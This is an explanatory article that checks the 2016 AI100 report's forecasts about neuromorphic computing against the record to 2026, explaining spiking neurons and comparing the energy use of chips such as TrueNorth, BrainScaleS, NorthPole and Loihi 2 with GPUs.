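# Neuromorphic computing in the 2016 AI100 report: the forecast and the record to 2026

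## What the 2016 report said about neuromorphic computing

Neuromorphic computing is the design of computers whose hardware copies some feature of biological neural networks, such as the brief pulses, called spikes, that nerve cells use to signal to one another, or the way a brain keeps memory and computation in the same place. Engineers hope these machines will run AI programs on less energy than ordinary computers need. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), listed the field among the "hot" areas of AI research. The report said that brain-inspired computers had yet to show clear big wins but might soon become commonplace, and that a larger wave of AI might come once neural networks ran on them.

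AI100 is a Stanford University project that began in autumn 2014 and is meant to last at least a century. Every five years its standing committee convenes a new panel to assess the state of AI. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel, whose seventeen members came from AI research, law, political science, policy and economics. The committee asked the panel to consider AI in a typical North American city in 2030, and the panel organized most of the report around eight areas of life, from transportation to entertainment. In the preface, the committee hoped that the report would be "useful for both its failures and successes in accurately predicting" the course of AI.

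### Computers, networks and chips

The panel began its paragraph on neuromorphic computing with the von Neumann architecture, the design that nearly all computers follow. It has separate parts for memory, instruction processing and input/output, so data must travel between them. To add two numbers, the processor fetches an instruction and the numbers from memory, adds the numbers and sends the result back.

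A deep neural network is a program with many layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is one more adjustable number. Early researchers took the idea from the flow of information between nerve cells, but the resemblance is loose, and the computer is just multiplying and adding. A layer of 1,000 units that each read 1,000 inputs has a million weights, and a von Neumann computer must bring each one from memory to the processor before using it.

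Training sets the weights. The usual method is backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. An optimisation method such as gradient descent then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The constant η sets the step size, and the computer repeats the procedure over many examples. Inference is the later stage, in which the trained network processes new input without changing its weights. To train a network, a chip must keep the intermediate results of each layer, work backwards through the layers and change every weight by small, fairly exact amounts, none of which inference requires.

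Most of this arithmetic consists of independent multiplications, which a graphics processing unit (GPU) can do in parallel. GPUs became the standard hardware for deep learning. AI100 credited the recent leap in computer vision partly to large-scale computing, "especially on GPUs", along with large data sets and better algorithms. However, a GPU still keeps its main memory separate from its arithmetic units. When the panel wrote that deep networks ran on "standard von Neumann architectures", it must have been including GPUs, since many of those networks ran on them.

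### What the panel claimed

The paragraph on neuromorphic computing is the last of eleven entries in the section on AI research trends, though its position carries no meaning. The panel said the listed areas were getting more attention than others "by one metric or another" but were "not necessarily more important or valuable than other ones". Neuromorphic computing is the only entry about the design of the computer itself. The panel acknowledged elsewhere that it focused on software, as did the AI community. It gave no source for anything in the neuromorphic computing paragraph.

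The report's firmest statement is that, after the success of deep networks, manufacturers were "actively pursuing alternative models of computing", especially models based on what is known about biological neural networks. The aim was to make hardware more efficient and robust. The statement describes what companies were doing in 2016, so a handful of serious corporate projects would be enough to confirm it, but university research alone would not. It covers only what manufacturers were aiming for, so a project that failed to save any energy would still count in its favour. The panel did not define efficiency or robustness. Efficiency could mean less energy per calculation, or more calculations per second from the same chip. Robustness could mean that a machine keeps working when some of its parts fail, or that it copes with noisy input.

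The 2016 report said that neuromorphic computers had "not yet clearly demonstrated big wins" and were "just beginning to become commercially viable". It did not define a big win. A reasonable standard is a useful task on which a neuromorphic machine beats the best conventional chip by a wide margin, in energy or speed, without losing accuracy. The evidence for commercial viability would be customers who put the machines into products, rather than laboratories that buy them for study. The two standards are separate, because a chip could perform very well in tests and find no buyers, or sell modestly in a niche where nobody has compared it with the alternatives.

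The first of the two forecasts is much weaker than it looks. The panel wrote "it is possible" that neuromorphic computers would become commonplace in the near future, "even if only as additions to their von Neumann cousins". Taken literally, this is almost impossible to refute, because something that never happened may still have been possible. The forecast also doesn't require neuromorphic computers to replace anything. It would be met if enough ordinary phones had a small brain-inspired circuit beside the main processor.

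The panel was more cautious here than it was about cars. "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace," it wrote, using the same adjective without "possible". The transportation chapter also gives some idea of what the panel meant by the near future. It expected sensing algorithms to surpass human drivers "in the near future", and in the same paragraph it cited a prediction that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020, which suggests a period of several years. By December 2026 that period has passed, although the report's own horizon of 2030 has not. A fair test treats the forecast as a claim that widespread use was a real possibility, and checks whether large numbers of everyday devices now contain neuromorphic parts.

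The other forecast is more ambitious. The panel wrote that deep networks had already made "a splash in the application landscape" and that "a larger wave may hit" when they could be "trained and executed on dedicated neuromorphic hardware". At the time, computers only "simulated" them. The forecast is hedged with "may" and depends on a demanding condition. The hardware must work with deep networks, the kind GPUs were already running, so success with some other brain-like program would not meet the condition. It must also train the networks, so a chip that only runs a network already trained on a GPU meets half of the condition.

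The panel's forecast would be right if neuromorphic machines came to train and run deep networks and a larger wave of new applications followed as a result. If the machines did so and little followed, the forecast would be wrong in substance, although the word "may" would keep it from being technically false. The larger wave could also arrive on conventional hardware. That would not strictly contradict the panel, which never wrote that neuromorphic hardware was the only route, but it would remove most of the reason to wait for that hardware.

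The word "simulated" is also questionable, because it suggests that a neural network has a natural physical form that an ordinary computer can only imitate. That fits a program that models nerve cells and their spikes moment by moment. But a typical deep network is a set of sums and products, and a GPU that computes them is running the network itself. Whether another kind of machine could do the same calculations more efficiently has to be measured.

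The report's overview gives a shorter and less guarded account, with no forecast and no warning about the lack of wins. It defines neuromorphic computing as technologies that "seek to mimic biological neural networks" to make hardware efficient and robust, and that often abandon the von Neumann computer's division into separate parts. Because of the word "often", the definition allows a neuromorphic machine to keep its memory separate if it imitates the brain in some other respect.

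### Two readings of "dedicated neuromorphic hardware"

How accurate the forecast of a larger wave has proved depends heavily on what counts as neuromorphic. The panel may have meant only hardware that takes its design from the brain, or any hardware built for neural networks, whether or not it resembles a brain. The broader definition would include AI accelerators in general, such as Google's TPU.

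The broad reading has some support. The sentence is about deep networks and "dedicated" hardware, and a chip made solely for their arithmetic is dedicated hardware. In its chapter on the definition of AI, the panel also wrote of recent progress in "hardware tailored for neural-network-based computing", a phrase that fits an accelerator. But the footnote to that phrase cites the paper on IBM's TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking neurons. In 2016 the panel apparently saw no need to distinguish hardware modelled on the brain, such as TrueNorth, from hardware for neural networks in general.

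The narrow reading still fits the text better. Both versions of the panel's description tie the word to biological neural networks, and the forecast contrasts neuromorphic hardware with von Neumann architectures. By that contrast, an accelerator that fetches its weights from a separate memory counts as von Neumann, however specialised its arithmetic. Later usage also supports the narrow reading. Chen, Puri and colleagues (2026), writing on how AI and hardware shape each other, list neuromorphic processors among the emerging kinds of AI hardware, separately from GPUs and TPUs. The broad reading is also more generous to the forecast, because the success of any specialised AI chip would count towards it. The forecast would then predict little more than that companies would build special chips for a popular kind of program.

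### Chips in the rest of the report

The panel named no machine in its paragraph on neuromorphic computing, and TrueNorth is the only neuromorphic chip it cited anywhere. It used the word "neuromorphic" only in that paragraph and in the overview. Neither the eight chapters on daily life nor the policy recommendations rely on such hardware. The historical appendix mentions the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 model based on biological neurons, as an ancestor of neural-network programs, but does not mention brain-inspired chips.

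When the panel discussed chips in practical settings, it meant conventional ones. The overview lists "better chips" among the things that would improve robots. In the transportation chapter, a footnote on deep learning in cars cites a news story about a new chip from Qualcomm, a maker of phone processors.

The fullest discussion is in the chapter on home robots. Phone-chip makers such as Qualcomm and Samsung were selling compact modules with eight or more processor cores and specialised circuits for cryptography, cameras and "certain perceptual algorithms". The panel concluded that cheap devices "will be able to support much more onboard AI". It thus expected ordinary phone technology to serve low-power devices that have to make sense of their surroundings, which are an obvious place to use neuromorphic chips. The panel stated this competing hardware forecast more confidently, writing "will"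 where the paragraph on neuromorphic computing has "possible".

### What AI100 has said since

In 2021, the second AI100 panel reread the first report and added notes to the online edition. The paragraph on neuromorphic computing is unchanged in AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa, Berger et al., 2021) summarises the main points of comparison between the two reports. It focuses on international security, military uses and the social harms of AI, and does not mention neuromorphic hardware.

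The 2021 panel also did not mention neuromorphic computing in AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, the chapter where a success would most naturally have appeared. The panel attributed most of the visible progress to deep learning and reinforcement learning, "powered by large-scale data and computing resources". It described language models with billions of adjustable parameters, and programs for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, that finished 100 times faster than three years earlier. In the same chapter, the panel wrote that old, optimistic predictions about fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize", but it made no such judgment about neuromorphic computers.

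The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of twelve. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the report's twelve main takeaways, and neuromorphic hardware appears in none of them. Two concern the problem such hardware was supposed to ease. The panel wrote that the growth of AI systems was running into limits on computing power, and that investment in AI infrastructure was straining supplies of energy and fresh water. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel expects the next phase to rest on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

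The absence of neuromorphic computing from the twelve takeaways is informative, even though a list that short must omit most research fields. The first takeaway attributes the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years to ever more computing power and data. If brain-inspired hardware had set off the larger wave that the first panel thought possible, it would belong in that takeaway.

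## Which machines count as neuromorphic

In 2016 engineers used the word "neuromorphic" for machines as different as a chip that ran on less than a tenth of a watt and a planned network of a million ordinary processors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Neuromorphic Computing* (2016), the report of a US Department of Energy workshop held two months before the AI100 report came out, proposed the definition "Neural-inspired systems for non–von Neumann computational architectures", which is broad enough to cover all of them. The machines are easier to compare by four narrower properties, and a machine can have some of these without the others.

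### Four properties

The clearest break with the von Neumann design is placing memory beside computation, with each weight stored next to the circuit that uses it so that it doesn't have to travel. This is partly a matter of degree, because ordinary processors also keep recently used data in small caches nearby. A stricter test is whether the chip stores all the weights of a running network this way.

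With communication by spikes, every pulse is identical, so the only information is which unit sent it and when.

An event-driven circuit works only when a signal reaches it and is otherwise nearly idle. Spiking machines usually operate this way, but a GPU can simulate spikes by recalculating every neuron at every time step, whether or not a signal has reached it.

The last property is having analog circuits that imitate neurons. A digital circuit represents a quantity as a pattern of 0s and 1s, whereas an analog circuit uses a voltage or current that can take any value in a range. The voltage in an analog neuron rises and falls by roughly the same law as the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. The circuit's physics produces this behavior, so the chip does not have to calculate the voltage.

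The word originally had this narrower, analog sense. Carver Mead, in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), wanted designers to build with what transistors do naturally. Currents that meet on a wire add together, for instance, while a typical digital chip of the time switched about 10,000 transistors for a single operation. One of Mead's examples was a silicon retina, a grid of light sensors joined by resistors. The resistors average the brightness around each point, and the circuit outputs the difference between the point and its surroundings. This history is open to dispute, since a slide in the University of Washington's *Neuromorphic engineering* gives an "original definition" that also covers machines that borrow only the nervous system's way of representing information.

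### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in a typical deep network keeps nothing from one input to the next. A spiking neuron has a potential, a running total that carries over from one moment to the next. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the usual simple version, the potential V changes at each time step t:

V(t) = λ·V(t−1) + w₁x₁(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old potential that remains after each step. Each x is 1 if a spike has just arrived on that input and 0 if not, so the neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that spiked. If V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends out a spike and V returns to 0.

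Suppose λ is 0.5, θ is 10, and the neuron has three inputs: A with weight 6, B with weight 4 and C with weight −3.

| Step | Spikes arriving | Potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 + 6 = 6 | No spike |
| 2 | None | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | No spike |
| 3 | A and C | 0.5 × 3 + 6 − 3 = 4.5 | No spike |
| 4 | A and B | 0.5 × 4.5 + 6 + 4 = 12.25 | Spike, then reset to 0 |

The leak makes timing matter. If the potential starts at 0 and spikes from A and B arrive in the same step, it reaches exactly 10 and the neuron fires. If B's spike arrives one step after A's, the potential reaches only 3 + 4 = 7, and the neuron doesn't fire.

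The rule varies between real machines. The neurons in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues, 2017) had a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so about 5% of the potential leaked away every millisecond. *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016) describes IBM's TrueNorth chip, on which the leak is a fixed amount per step, however high the potential.

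### The machines of 2016

TrueNorth, which IBM presented in August 2014, is an entirely digital chip with 4,096 cores of 256 neurons each, or about a million neurons in total. It has 256 million synapses, the connections that hold the weights. Esser and colleagues put the chip's power use at 70 milliwatts in real-time operation, and Merolla and colleagues (2014) measured 63 milliwatts while it processed video. Each core has 12.75 kilobytes of its own memory, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). About 8 kilobytes are enough to record which of the core's 65,536 synapses are switched on, and each neuron has a table of four possible synapse strengths.

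TrueNorth could not learn, because its synapses stayed as the user had set them. *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (Modha, 2014) described learning on the chip only as something IBM hoped to add. However, TrueNorth could run deep networks trained elsewhere. Esser and colleagues trained networks on GPUs, restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1 to suit the chip, and then loaded them onto TrueNorth. The networks came close to the best accuracy of the time on eight standard image and sound datasets. IBM had therefore met the "executed" half of AI100's condition six months before the panel published it. However, the demonstration used little of what makes a spiking neuron different, because the team configured each neuron so that its potential returned to 0 before every new image. This turned the neuron into an ordinary unit with a one-bit output.

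SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, consists of ordinary digital processors joined by an unusual network. In *Overview of the SpiNNaker system architecture*, Furber, Lester and colleagues planned a machine with up to 1,036,800 small ARM cores that would simulate a billion neurons, about 1% of the human brain's total, in real time. They based this size on the activity of a billion biological neurons with a thousand inputs each. Those neurons have a trillion synapses and, if they fire about ten times a second, produce 10¹³ synaptic events per second. At 20 instructions per event, simulating them takes about a million processors, each running 200 million instructions per second. The full machine would use at most 90 kilowatts. By 2014 the project had delivered systems with up to 2,500 processors, according to Furber, Galluppi and Temple (2014).

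When a simulated neuron on SpiNNaker fires, its core sends out a 40-bit packet that identifies the neuron, and the network copies the packet to every core that needs it. Packets can arrive late or get lost in heavy traffic, which the designers accepted because brains also tolerate unreliable parts. Because software defines the neurons, users can program almost any learning rule.

BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, is much closer to Mead's idea. Schmitt and colleagues describe a silicon wafer with 384 connected chips, 196,608 analog neurons and 43 million synapses. The neurons send their spikes as digital signals. Small, fast circuits make the whole system run 10,000 times faster than biology, so a day of brain activity takes under nine seconds. A wafer module draws up to 2 kilowatts, although much of that power is needed for the speed. According to its design figures, BrainScaleS uses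 0.1 nanojoules per synaptic event when every synapse is busy, about four times the 0.026 nanojoules that *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* reports for TrueNorth.

Unlike TrueNorth's synapses, those of BrainScaleS include circuits that change their weights in response to spikes. But Schmitt and colleagues trained a deep network on BrainScaleS without relying on these circuits. They ran the network on the wafer, recorded its activity, calculated the weight changes by backpropagation and wrote them back. This came closer than TrueNorth to training on neuromorphic hardware, but the backpropagation still ran on a conventional computer. After a few dozen rounds, the network was nearly as accurate as its software model, even though some properties of the analog neurons varied by 10% from one to the next. The network had only 135 units and sorted 10-by-10-pixel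 images into five digit classes.

Stanford's Neurogrid is also analog. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (Indiveri and Liu, 2015) describes it as a board of 16 chips that model up to a million neurons and billions of connections. Its transistors work on extremely small currents, which keeps the circuits slow enough to run at the brain's speed and to control a robot. The design reuses one synapse circuit for spikes from many sources, which saves space but leaves nowhere to store a separately learned weight for each connection. Neurogrid therefore could not learn without help from another computer.

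Qualcomm's Zeroth is the hardest to assess. Qualcomm (2013) announced a processor built around spiking networks and showed a robot that learned to visit only white boxes when its trainers rewarded it. MIT Technology Review's *Neuromorphic Chips* said it could become the first large commercial neuromorphic platform. But the company published no details of the architecture, as Electronics360's *Qualcomm Working on Neural Processor Core* (2013) noted. Qualcomm was the company best placed to put neuromorphic hardware in phones, but by March 2015, a year and a half before the AI100 report, it had widened Zeroth to include conventional deep networks, trained on large computers and run on its standard Snapdragon phone chips (Qualcomm, 2015). All the new achievements it described used conventional networks, and it called computing with spikes "an ongoing effort".

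### What the funders hoped for

TrueNorth came out of SyNAPSE, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2008 to build a computer that could sense, perceive and act somewhat as people do. By August 2014, DARPA had spent about $53 million on the part that IBM led, according to Scientific American's *Brain Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*. The A and P in SyNAPSE stand for "Adaptive Plastic", where plastic means able to change with experience. TrueNorth met the programme's target of a million neurons but lacked this ability. Modha nevertheless hoped to see the chip in phones, cars and medical imaging, and to fit 4,096 chips into a rack that would use about 4 kilowatts.

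The European Union's Human Brain Project supported both SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, mainly as tools for neuroscience. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) lists the aims of BrainScaleS as faster brain research and the study of energy-efficient computing and AI. A simulator can help biologists understand the brain without running deep networks well, so both machines could succeed as neuroscience tools without supporting AI100's forecast.

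Participants in the Department of Energy's workshop wanted a new research programme. Like the AI100 panel, they expected neuromorphic machines to complement von Neumann computers, not replace them, but they were less optimistic about the market. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that companies had not put most of their neuromorphic products on sale and that the best uses for the machines were "yet to be well defined". A year later, Aimone (2017) wrote in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* that TrueNorth, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS had met with "mixed receptions" because they lacked clear applications. These accounts suggest that the panel was right about the lack of big wins and somewhat too optimistic about commercial viability.

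### Hard cases

The table shows which properties each machine has. It includes NorthPole, a later IBM chip, because that chip separates two properties that TrueNorth combined.

| Machine | Memory beside computation | Spikes | Event-driven | Analog neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpiNNaker | Only in part | Yes | Yes | No |
| BrainScaleS | Yes | Yes | For spikes; neurons run continuously | Yes |
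| Neurogrid | Mostly | Yes | For spikes; neurons run continuously | Yes |
| Zeroth (2013 plan) | Not published | Yes | Not published | Not published |
| GPU or TPU | No | No | No | No |
| NorthPole | Yes | No | No | No |

Indiveri and Liu argue that SpiNNaker does not solve the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay from moving data between memory and processor, because its ARM cores organise memory much as other computers do. The designers' own figures support this. They expected each core to model about a million synapses at 4 bytes each, which takes 4 megabytes, but a core has only 64 kilobytes of data memory. Nearly all the synaptic weights must therefore sit in a separate memory chip that 18 cores share. SpiNNaker's way of communicating, rather than its memory, is modelled on the brain.

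GPUs and Google's TPU run neural networks but have none of the four properties. Oak Ridge National Laboratory still counted the TPU under its "broad definition", as neural-inspired hardware with a non–von Neumann design, but this stretches both terms. Running neural networks isn't enough to make a machine neuromorphic, since any laptop can do it.

NorthPole keeps a network's weights among its arithmetic units but passes ordinary numbers between them rather than spikes. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) nevertheless reviews it alongside TrueNorth and SpiNNaker.

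Whether neuromorphic hardware succeeded therefore depends on which properties the word requires. If it requires analog neurons, as Mead insisted, the only 2016 evidence is BrainScaleS and Neurogrid, and TrueNorth's results do not count. Requiring spikes instead adds TrueNorth and SpiNNaker but excludes NorthPole, however well it performs. If the requirement is memory beside computation, NorthPole qualifies and SpiNNaker mostly does not. Under the workshop's broad definition, even the TPU's success supports the forecast.

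AI100's description best fits machines with at least one of the four properties. This criterion excludes GPUs and TPUs but includes NorthPole. A machine's success should be credited to the property responsible for it. If NorthPole succeeded, that would be evidence for putting memory beside computation, but it would not show that spikes are useful.

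## Why brain-inspired hardware was expected to save energy, and what tests showed

Placing memory beside computation and communicating by spikes should save energy for different reasons, so a chip can benefit from one without the other. The full argument for neuromorphic hardware has four premises:

1. Moving data costs more energy than calculating with it.
2. Placing memory beside computation removes much of that cost.
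3. Spikes save more, because a silent neuron costs little.
4. Neural networks keep their accuracy on such hardware.

### The cost of moving data

The usual evidence is a set of estimates by Mark Horowitz, a Stanford University engineer, in the 2014 paper "Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)". They apply to chips of the 45-nanometre generation. Newer generations have smaller numbers and generally need less energy per calculation. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) reprints the figures, in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule:

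| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte cache | 10 |
| Read 64 bits from a 1-megabyte cache | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from DRAM | 1,300 to 2,600 |

DRAM is a computer's main memory, separate from the processor. A 64-bit read delivers two 32-bit weights, so fetching each weight takes 650 to 1,300 picojoules, about 175 to 350 times as much energy as multiplying by it.

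The gap between the energy needed to fetch data and the energy needed to compute with it has since grown. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) reports that a 32-bit multiplication took 1.31 pJ on 7-nanometre chips, while a read from ordinary DRAM took about 1,300 pJ. Fetching a weight took about 500 times as much energy as using it. High-bandwidth memory, which is used in data-centre GPUs, needs 250 to 450 pJ per read, lowering the ratio to between 95 and 170. GPU makers have therefore narrowed the gap without using brain-inspired designs.

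These ratios compare one read with one multiplication, but a chip can use a weight many times after fetching it. A GPU that processes a batch of 64 inputs together can read each weight once and multiply by it 64 times. By Horowitz's lower DRAM figure, the read then adds about 10 pJ to each multiplication instead of 650. After about 175 uses, the arithmetic has used more energy than the read. Data movement is therefore a bigger problem for a device that handles one input at a time, such as a drone reacting to its camera, than for a data centre that can group requests from many users.

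### Memory beside computation

UPMEM, for example, builds small processors into memory chips so that data travels a shorter distance. By the company's own figures, which Lee and Bruck quote, a conventional server uses 3,010 pJ for a 64-bit operation, 3,000 of them to move data, while UPMEM's chips use 170 pJ. But the shorter distance saves energy only if the task suits the processors. A later evaluation of the real hardware found savings of only 11 to 20% on some database operations, and 58% higher energy use on others.

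IBM's NorthPole, which doesn't use spikes, is a better test for neural networks. The chip has 256 cores, each with 0.75 megabytes of memory, and a 32-megabyte buffer for input and output. All the weights and intermediate results stay on the chip during inference. NorthPole doesn't train networks, so IBM trains them on other machines first.

*Neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time*, IBM's 2023 paper on the chip in *Science*, reports that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU of a comparable 12-nanometre generation when running ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. Its delay per image was 22 times shorter. NAND Research (2023) identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100 and puts NorthPole's energy advantage over the newer H100 at five times. The V100 is the better comparison for judging the design because it was made with similar manufacturing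 technology, though the H100 comparison was more useful to someone choosing a chip in 2023.

A year later, IBM tried a language model with 3 billion parameters. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran it on 16 cards that together drew 672 watts and served 28 requests at once. A token is a word or piece of a word, and NorthPole produced 42.2 tokens per joule. The GPU results depended heavily on batch size:

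| GPU | Generation | Batch size | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 nm | 1 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100 | 4 nm | 16 | 4.78 | 9 times |
| L4 | 5 nm | 1 | 1.50 | 28 times |
| L4 | 5 nm | 64 | 19.18 | 2.2 times |

IBM's headline figure, a 72.7-fold energy advantage over an H100 working on a single request, is probably too high. The team could not measure GPU power at each batch size, so it assumed that the H100 always drew 700 watts, although a GPU with little to do may draw much less. The GPUs also passed 16-bit numbers between layers while NorthPole passed 4-bit ones, because the team knew of no GPU software for the 4-bit version. The 2.2-fold advantage over the L4, however, understates NorthPole's value when speed matters, because at that batch size the L4 took 46 milliseconds per token and NorthPole took one. NorthPole also used much older manufacturing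 technology than either GPU.

The NorthPole version was almost as accurate as the 16-bit original on a GPU, scoring 0.292 against 0.300 on a test of writing Python programs. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute the performance mainly to the speed of the on-chip memory and secondarily to the lower precision, which supports the case for placing memory beside computation.

This design limits memory capacity. Each NorthPole chip has 224 megabytes in total, so a large model must be spread over many chips. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) needed 84 cards for a model with 8 billion parameters and 440 cards, in 28 servers, for one with 120 billion. The smaller model's weights take up only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but the cards must also store intermediate results for the text of every conversation, so longer texts leave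 room for fewer users. The smaller model served 28 users with up to 2,048 tokens each. A GPU's separate memory wastes energy but lets a few chips hold a large model.

### When spikes save energy

The simplest argument for spikes concerns arithmetic. A conventional network multiplies and adds once for every connection, which costs 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 pJ on Horowitz's figures. A spiking network only adds a weight whenever a spike arrives, at 0.9 pJ. If s is the average number of spikes that each connection carries while the network processes one input, spikes use less energy when

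0.9 × s < 4.6, or s < 5.1

Few spiking networks would fail this test. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) applied the same figures to several image networks and estimated that conventional versions would use 1.8 to 12.6 times as much energy as the spiking ones. The paper acknowledged that the estimate left out data movement, but predicted that real neuromorphic chips would do even better.

Adding the cost of reading weights changes the answer. Spikes arrive at different times, so a simple spiking chip reads the weight again for each one. From an 8-kilobyte cache, a 32-bit weight costs 5 pJ, which brings the cost of a spike to 5.9 pJ. If a conventional chip uses each weight 100 times per read, the read adds only 0.05 pJ to each of its operations. Spikes now win when

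5.9 × s < 4.65, or s < 0.79

In the best case in *Attacking the Spike*, with 0.41 spikes per connection, the advantage falls from 12.6-fold to 1.9-fold. In the worst case, with 2.87 spikes per connection, a 1.8-fold advantage becomes a 3.6-fold disadvantage.

The break-even point also depends on precision and on where the weights are stored. With 8-bit integers, multiplication takes so little energy that the break-even point drops to about 0.2 spikes per connection. With 32-bit weights in DRAM, it drops to about 0.02, so spikes are rarely worth using unless memory is nearby. If the conventional chip can't reuse its weights at all, however, the break-even point rises to 1.6.

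*To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) points out that a real spiking chip uses additional energy to keep reading and updating each neuron's potential, so a chip without multipliers is not necessarily more efficient. Conventional chips can also save energy by skipping inputs that are exactly zero, which are common in many networks.

*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) included these effects in a more careful comparison. A neuron that can fire once in each of five time steps has six possible outputs, from no spikes to five. A conventional network can represent six values with 3 bits. The team therefore paired each spiking network with a conventional network of the same structure and just enough bits to match its outputs, then modelled the energy use of both on a specialised chip. With five time steps,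 the spiking network used less energy only if its neurons fired in fewer than 5.7% of the steps on average, or about 0.29 spikes per connection.

Actual networks usually fired more often than that. The team measured how active several pairs of networks were and entered the results into its energy model:

| Task and network | Time steps | Accuracy, spiking / conventional | Energy, spiking ÷ conventional |
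|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 10 classes (VGG16) | 3 | 82.1% / 81.7% | 0.99 |
| Small images, 10 classes (VGG16) | 5 | 91.8% / 92.2% | 1.41 |
| ImageNet photographs (RepVGG) | 10 | 78.2% / 78.3% | 2.23 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 3 | 89.9% / 90.1% | 1.50 |

Spiking networks had little trouble with accuracy, but they often needed more time steps to reach it, and each extra step used energy. The energy penalty was largest for a spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2, which needed 3.8 times the energy of its conventional counterpart when run with 15 time steps.

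The strongest objection to these results is that they depend on how chips send spikes today. Following published figures for Intel's first Loihi chip, Yan and colleagues assumed that moving one bit as a spike takes 12 times as much energy as moving it in a steady stream, because each spike needs its own address and routing. Under that assumption, the spiking network used less energy in one of 12 tests with VGG16. That number rose to 12 when the two methods took equal energy, and to seven when each value was encoded in the timing of at most one spike. With better routing and sparser codes, spiking networks could therefore still save energy.

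Other hardware-aware studies found that counting arithmetic operations can't settle whether spikes save energy. According to Yan and colleagues, Dampfhoffer and colleagues drew this conclusion in "Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?" (2023) from limits on spike activity and data reuse, combined with case studies of Eyeriss, a conventional accelerator design. In "Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?" (2023), Bhattacharjee, Yin and colleagues used two hardware simulators and found that the real savings differed greatly from the usual estimates, partly because spiking chips repeat calculations and data movements at every time step.

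### Measurements on Loihi 2

These break-even points come from models, but Intel's Loihi 2 allows tests on a working chip. It has 120 cores that store weights and neuron states locally, and each neuron runs a small program. Neurons can send multi-bit numbers as well as simple spikes, so the chip can run event-driven networks that are not strictly spiking. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips, has about 1.15 billion neurons, and draws at most 2,600 watts.

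Most recent tests compare Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer for edge devices. One task was to remove noise from live audio, which arrives in steps 8 milliseconds apart. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) reports that Loihi 2 used 1,128 microjoules per step. The Jetson used 36,528 microjoules per step (32 times as much) when it processed steps one at a time, and 3,720 (3.3 times as much) when it processed ten together. The larger ratio is fairer for live calls, because a device has to wait for ten steps to arrive before it can group them. However, the Jetson used 32-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights and 16-bit signals, and a better optimised Jetson program might narrow the gap.

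The language-model results are more tentative. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter model that replaces most multiplication with addition. From a preliminary implementation, they estimated that Loihi 2 would need 405 millijoules to generate a token. Conventional models of 400 and 500 million parameters needed at least 719 and 785 millijoules on the Jetson. An H100 running the adapted model needed about 10,000, but such a large GPU is poorly suited to running a small model for one user. The H100 used less energy than Loihi 2 to read a 16,000-token text, which a GPU can process in parallel. It needed 0.9 millijoules per token, against 3.7 for Loihi 2.

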